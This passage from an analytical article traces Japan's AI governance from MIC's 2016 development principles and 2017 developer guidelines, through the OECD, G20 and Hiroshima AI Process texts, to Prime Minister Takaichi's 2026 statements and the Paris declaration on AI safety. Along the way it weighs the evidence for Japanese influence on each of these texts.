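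Under Kozuka's strict reading of the principle, a developer is not excused when a system learns to cause harm after the original programming is finished, and must make it possible to check afterwards how the system learned. "Must" seems too strong for a non-binding text that refers to paying attention and taking reasonable measures, but Kozuka's reading fits the drafters' reason for singling out software that learns.

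### Kozuka's legal analysis

Kozuka calls the guidelines "state-induced self-regulation". Developers would apply the rules to themselves, but a government ministry organised the drafting. This distinguishes the guidelines from the Asilomar principles, which academics and industry leaders wrote privately. Kozuka groups the guidelines with other cases where Japan has no statute yet and fears that early legislation would stifle a technology, but still wants the public to trust it. He also says Japan has rarely used strict liability (liability for harm without proof of fault) to win acceptance for new technologies.

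He also argues that the drafters carefully avoided the question of liability. They often wrote about risk, but not about who pays when a system causes harm or what happens to a developer who ignores a principle. A lawyer might still see possible liability where a developer skipped the recommended tests. He also worries that the emphasis on explanation could imply that a developer only has to explain how a system works, while the user bears the consequences. He points out that accountability can also mean taking responsibility for the results.

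Kozuka suggests that the state had a reason to organise a text with no legal force, because developers might use it as a "safe harbour". Following the guidelines would not free them from liability, but it could help to show that they had no bad motive. This is his inference, and the guidelines contain no such promise. The December list shows that MIC's staff had considered legal protection for users who relied on certified AI, though not for developers, so the later omission of liability was probably deliberate.

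A safe harbour would be most useful if other countries recognised it, and Kozuka links this to Japan's wish to lead the international discussion. He considers that ambition an exception, because Japan had usually been "reactive and selective" in efforts to harmonise laws across borders. MIC had less control at home, where the Cabinet Office started its own work on AI principles in spring 2018 and received MIC's guidelines as discussion material. Kozuka could not yet tell how much of the guidelines would survive.

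### Guidelines for users

When an AI system keeps learning after its release, its behavior depends partly on its users. A hospital that trains a diagnostic system on its own patients' records, for example, chooses data that the developer may never see. The Conference therefore addressed users next, publishing ten draft AI utilization principles in July 2018 that it again described as non-binding soft law.

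The summary of *報告書2018* (2018) ("Report 2018") lists the ten principles as proper use, proper learning, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. "Proper learning" concerns the quality of the data used to train a system. Fairness, which the text for developers covered only in its comments on ethics, became a separate principle. Controllability and user assistance no longer appeared as headings.

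"User" here includes companies that offer services based on someone else's AI. The Conference asked more of these companies than of consumers. For instance, it asked everyone to take care over safety, but only service providers and business users to pay attention to transparency. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the resulting AI Utilization Guidelines, which also have ten principles, to August 2019.

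The developers' guidelines officially remained a draft for international discussion. Ichikawa (2025) still lists both the 2016 principles and the 2017 guidelines as drafts in a table of Japan's AI policies. In 2024, MIC and the economy ministry merged the 2017 and 2019 texts with a third set of guidelines. But in their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they called the 2017 text "AI development guidelines", without the word "draft".

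## What influence did the proposal have?

Takaichi's proposal started a discussion of AI principles among the G7 governments, and their ministers acknowledged this in 2017. There is much less evidence that her eight principles shaped the wording of later international texts. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 resemble them in most respects, but this could have other explanations. The influence is clearest inside Japan, where successive governments have continued to rely on soft law, although they dropped controllability as a separate principle.

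### From Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20

When the G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate on AI. This is better evidence of influence than MIC's own reports, because governments other than Japan's endorsed that statement. But the ministers did not credit the eight principles themselves, and they did not adopt them in Turin either.

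The next month MIC and the OECD held a conference on AI policy in Paris. MIC's experts had finished their draft guidelines in July, so Japan could present a full text to interested officials and researchers. This gave Japan a chance to influence the OECD's work, but it is not evidence that the OECD's drafters took anything from the Japanese text.

The OECD then convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, who worked on principles between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's members and six other countries adopted the resulting recommendation in May 2019. The recommendation's preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and existing OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct. The recommendation refers to work on AI in other forums only in general terms and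 does not name Japan's principles.

MIC had also used the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as models in 2016. The two sets of AI principles therefore draw on the same earlier guidelines, and could be similar even if neither group of drafters copied the other.

The link from the OECD to the G20 is much easier to prove. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers welcomed AI principles that they said were drawn from the OECD's recommendation. This extended the OECD's wording to non-member countries, including China and Russia.

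### What the OECD principles share with the eight

The OECD recommendation has five "value-based" principles, followed by five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. The table compares the principles with Takaichi's list.

| OECD principle (2019) | Related principles from 2016 | What the OECD text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None | Reducing inequality and protecting the environment |
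| Human-centred values and fairness | Ethics, privacy | The rule of law, democratic values, non-discrimination and labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its decisions |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security, safety | Risk management throughout a system's life, including foreseeable misuse |
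| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility for those who deploy or operate AI as well as those who develop it |

Six of the eight principles have a clear counterpart, but these six are also the most common. The British principles of 2010 already covered most of them, and an expert group drafting AI principles in 2018 would probably have included all six without Japan's influence.

The OECD text does not include user assistance or controllability as principles, though these are more distinctive and would be better evidence of influence. It says people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them, which is different from giving users suitable choices in advance. The 2019 version addresses control only through safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". A bank could meet that by having an employee review refused loans, even if nobody could shut the system down. The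 OECD did not add until 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Yoshinaga, an AI policy specialist at Keio University, makes the strongest case for Japanese influence. Yoshinaga writes that the eight principles "provided a foundation" for later discussions in the G7 and the OECD and "were reflected in" the OECD's principles. The first claim fits what the ministers wrote in Turin. For the second, Yoshinaga cites only an August 2019 report by the Conference toward AI Network Society, the MIC body that had turned the eight principles into guidelines.

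The claim may still be true. Japanese officials would have known what they argued for at the OECD, and they may well have won some of those arguments. But they also had a reason to see their own work in the result. Drafts or minutes showing that the OECD's experts adopted a Japanese suggestion would be much stronger evidence than a similarity between two lists.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan next chaired the G7 in 2023, and this time the group adopted principles for AI developers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In December, the G7 adopted a framework that included eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Yoshinaga describes it as the first international framework to combine the two.

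The approach was close to the one Takaichi had proposed. Japan used its presidency to seek common principles for developers, made them voluntary and left each country to choose its own form of regulation. Japan also tried to bring in countries outside the G7, as MIC had hoped to do with its 2017 draft. A "Friends Group", founded in May 2024, had 58 member countries and regions by October 2025.

This similarity shows continuity in Japanese diplomacy, but not that the 2023 text was based on the 2016 list. The G7 presented its guiding principles as building on the OECD AI Principles. Any influence from Takamatsu would therefore have to have come through the OECD, where the evidence is weakest, or through the habits of the Japanese officials involved.

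### What remained in Japan

The proposal's influence is easier to trace inside Japan, because the ministries reused their own texts. MIC wrote one set of guidelines for developers and another for users, and in 2019 the Cabinet Office published seven broader "social principles", which included education and fair competition. In 2022 the economy ministry, METI, wrote a practical guide with tools and case studies to help companies apply such principles. In April 2024 MIC and METI combined their three guides into the AI Guidelines for Business.

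By then the eight principles were one of many sources for the guidelines. According to Yoshinaga, the ministries also drew on the American standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, British security guidance and the European Union's AI Act. The ministries treat the guidelines as a "living document" and had updated them twice by March 2025. In 2016 the study group had advised regular revision.

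Controllability did not remain a separate principle. MIC had already dropped it from the headings of its 2018 principles for users. That made some sense because an office worker using a translation program cannot realistically redesign it to be controllable, but the omission makes less sense in guidelines that also cover developers. Yoshinaga suggests reviving the principle as AI systems become more autonomous.

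Japan also passed the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025. It imposes no direct penalties, such as fines, but ministries can ask companies for information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then issue guidance or advice. Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, said he wanted Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

The government's reasons for this restraint resemble the concerns MIC's critics raised in 2017. Officials fear that detailed rules would hold back innovation and that legislation would lag behind the technology. They also hope that AI will ease the labour shortage in an ageing country. Yoshinaga argues that voluntary rules work in Japan because companies fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter regulation later. Many leading companies also help write the guidelines, so it is awkward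 for them to ignore the rules.

This explanation is plausible, but Yoshinaga gives no figures on how many companies comply. Yoshinaga acknowledges that the model depends on trust and the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

Japan has never relied on soft law alone, however. The Road Traffic Act allows cars to drive themselves without human supervision only under certain conditions, and financial law requires high-speed algorithmic traders to register. Binding law therefore covers self-driving cars, which can injure people and are the machines closest to those in Asimov's stories. The government has also returned to procurement conditions, an idea that MIC's experts dropped in 2017. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued procurement rules for generative AI that apply the principles in the AI Guidelines for Business to government contracts. Suppliers can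 disregard those principles in the private market but may have to follow them to win a public contract.

### How Takaichi has described 2016

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and made AI central to her growth strategy. Her fullest account of the 2016 proposal is her message of 15 March 2026 to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Horiuchi, a deputy minister at MIC, read out for her. She recalled that she had expected AI to revolutionise the world's society and economy. She said that at the 2016 ministers' meeting she had called for international discussion of AI's effects and of development principles, and had "compiled" (取りまとめました) the "AI development principles".

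The first part closely matches the record. Takaichi called for that discussion and used almost the same words about revolutionary change at the press conference in Takamatsu.

The part about compiling the principles is more ambiguous. The Japanese sentence has no stated subject, so it could mean that she, her ministry or Japan compiled them. That would be fair, since MIC's study group had prepared the list two weeks earlier. But the verb often refers to bringing a discussion to a settled result, and here it comes just after a mention of the G7 meeting. A listener could easily conclude that the ministers had agreed on the principles there, when they had only received a draft.

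Takaichi then said that Japan had continued to take part in international discussions "under this thinking" and had launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. She was claiming that Japan's outlook had been consistent, which is easier to defend than a claim that the proposal directly influenced later texts. She did not mention the OECD principles.

Takaichi seems not to have mentioned her 2016 proposal when she addressed the other G7 leaders at Evian in France on 17 June. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she said that Japan had led international discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process. She also spoke about serious risks from the most advanced AI, the security of banks, telecommunications and electricity grids, and the safety of children. The ministry's summary is short and may have left out a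 mention of Takamatsu, but Hiroshima was clearly the achievement Japan wanted to emphasise.

On 10 July, at a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters, she promised to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. This could take Japan further from the 2016 approach. The Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026) also records her promise to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, the public body that develops methods for testing AI. She did not say whether companies would have to submit their systems. If they had to, Japan would go beyond even the voluntary certification that MIC's staff suggested in December 2016.

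Most of her speech was about investment. She asked ministers to speed up the use of AI robots and to create a global centre for AI robotics in Japan. She presented robotics as an industry to build, and raised the danger of misuse in connection with cyberattacks.

### The Paris meeting of November 2026

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety and security, which Takaichi joined online. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that cutting-edge AI was creating new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control. She argued that countries had to cooperate because the effects crossed borders. She also wanted more discussion of how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks, and said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. In Takamatsu ten years earlier, she had talked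 to the press mainly about prosperity and innovation.

It is unclear whether Japan endorsed the meeting's final declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

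Japan may have joined after the first list went out, since the Canadian government said the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The wording also suggests this, because the Dutch government may have used a later version. Its text refers to "verification", as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian text does not.

Two press reports suggest that Japan did not endorse the call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted only the original six countries on the evening of 10 November. The following day, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed. Both journalists could have relied on the earlier list. The Dutch government could also have mistakenly listed Japan instead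 of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that the Canadian government names as a signatory but the Dutch list omits. But that mistake would not explain why the Dutch list also adds Britain and Sierra Leone. The list makes Japan's endorsement plausible, but confirming it would require a statement from the Japanese government.

If Japan did hold back, its reason is unknown. It may have done so because the declaration fits poorly with Japanese law. Signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, and the AI Promotion Act gives Japan's authorities no penalties for enforcing such standards. But signing would not have obliged Takaichi to introduce fines. The declaration has little force of its own, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it for lacking teeth.

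The signatories listed the Hiroshima process, but not the Takamatsu meeting, among the efforts that had prepared the way for their declaration. They nevertheless returned to controllability, a principle that Japan's own guidelines had dropped. Developers who signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to include ways to shut down the models they control, even during training. This promise is more specific than the 2016 principle and much firmer than the 2017 request to "pay attention" to controllability.
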